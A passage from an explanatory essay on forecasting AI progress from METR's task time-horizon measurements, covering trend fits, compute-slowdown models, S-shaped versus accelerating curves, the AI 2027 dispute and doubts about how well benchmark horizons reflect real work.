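| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three rows use the same measurements up to the same date, but their predicted dates for the working year differ by two and a half years. The fit from 2024 covers the period most like the present but includes few models. An earlier version of the data had 15 leading models, ten of them released between May 2024 and November 2025. Over such a short period, one unusually good model near the end can change the slope considerably. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and notes that this leaves out uncertainty about the choice of tasks.

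Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better in five-fold cross-validation.

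GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Some of the rapid growth over the next two years may therefore reflect models crossing this flat stretch. That would exaggerate the trend from 2023, but it would explain less of the fast growth since 2025, because the leading models were already past the flat stretch by then.

Newer models have become too capable for METR's earlier tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time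 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the human times for the new long tasks are estimates. Even in the earlier set, METR used an expert's figure for 29 percent of the tasks because it had too few valid timings.

### What slower growth in compute would do

A trend fitted to release dates assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the date with computing power. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods. For methods, they use the idea-production equation from the discussion of publication counts, with the compute used for experiments as the only research input. If training and experiments get constant shares of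 total compute, then in the long run

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ measures how much the horizon responds to training compute with methods unchanged, and λ/β comes from the idea-production equation. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β, so a 1 percent increase in compute eventually goes with an increase of about 0.9 percent in the horizon. If compute grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

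The ratio of two steady growth rates is constant even if the two series are unrelated, so Whitfill and colleagues checked the relation between compute and horizon within two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks. The horizon began to level off for the largest models, but correcting for an inefficient balance of model size and data improved the fit to 95 percent. The check covered only two families, and most of the horizons were estimated indirectly from other benchmarks.

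They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows around 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown.

The forecast assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more compute. In a variant where researchers also matter, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But that variant counts only human staff, and recent evidence suggests that AI labour has begun to matter.

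Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study that used Anthropic's internal data. On the company's index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that figure very uncertain. The formula by Whitfill and colleagues requires growth in compute alone to determine the pace of progress, which is no longer the case if METR is right.

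Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to score and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

### Exponential, slower or faster

Others have questioned whether the trend is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's data and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025 and was already slowing. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Since a logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, the ceiling must have been roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that on METR's revised tasks, and three months after the paper was published, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude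 Mythos Preview.

The S-shaped curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm, so the comparison favoured the S-shaped curve. They acknowledged that the figures were not directly comparable and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not to make their own forecast.

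They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning, the technique of training models to work through a problem step by step. Growth looks exponential as long as each new technique takes off before the last one levels off. In their fit, reasoning would start slowing in June 2026. This version is harder to refute, since a further breakthrough could always explain continued progress.

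The dispute over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) concerned the opposite possibility. This widely read scenario came with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best software engineers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then all the doublings together take

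5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/0.1 = 50 months

and the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. For the first year, such a curve is nearly indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential:

| Time elapsed | Growth, constant doubling time | Growth, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 28-fold | 74-fold |
| 3 years | 147-fold | 4,300-fold |
| 4 years | 776-fold | 1.6 billion-fold |

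In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had little conceptual or empirical support for this curve, and that it strongly influenced their dates. The critique also objected to how the model treated AI's contribution to research before full automation, and argued that several curves could fit METR's few data points while predicting very different futures.

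Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he and his colleagues still expected growth to accelerate. They mainly argue that an AI able to outperform people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also think that a person who can do a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, so later doublings should be easier.

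These arguments make it plausible that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but they do not imply that the acceleration has started or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last. A forecaster can also choose a long but finite horizon as the milestone instead of an infinite one, and ordinary exponential growth will reach it.

In December 2025 the forecasters released a new version, the AI Futures Model. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, and models the contributions of computing power, programming and research judgement separately. A slowdown in compute therefore delays its milestones, as it does for Whitfill and colleagues. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research less before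 then. They still rely largely on judgement to set how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier.

### From a score to a date

Even a forecaster who knew METR's trend exactly would have to decide which horizon counts as the milestone. At a doubling time of 131 days, choosing a working year instead of a working month delays the forecast date by 15 months. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent delays it further, and some work requires far more than 80 percent.

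METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because a program can usually check the result. That suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, so models may have improved more on such tasks than on others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but its data for many of them were less reliable. In the November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

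Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. He finds that the 80 percent success horizon for OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and people may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But if the gap is real, AI may reach a one-month horizon on the benchmark well before it can do a month of ordinary research.
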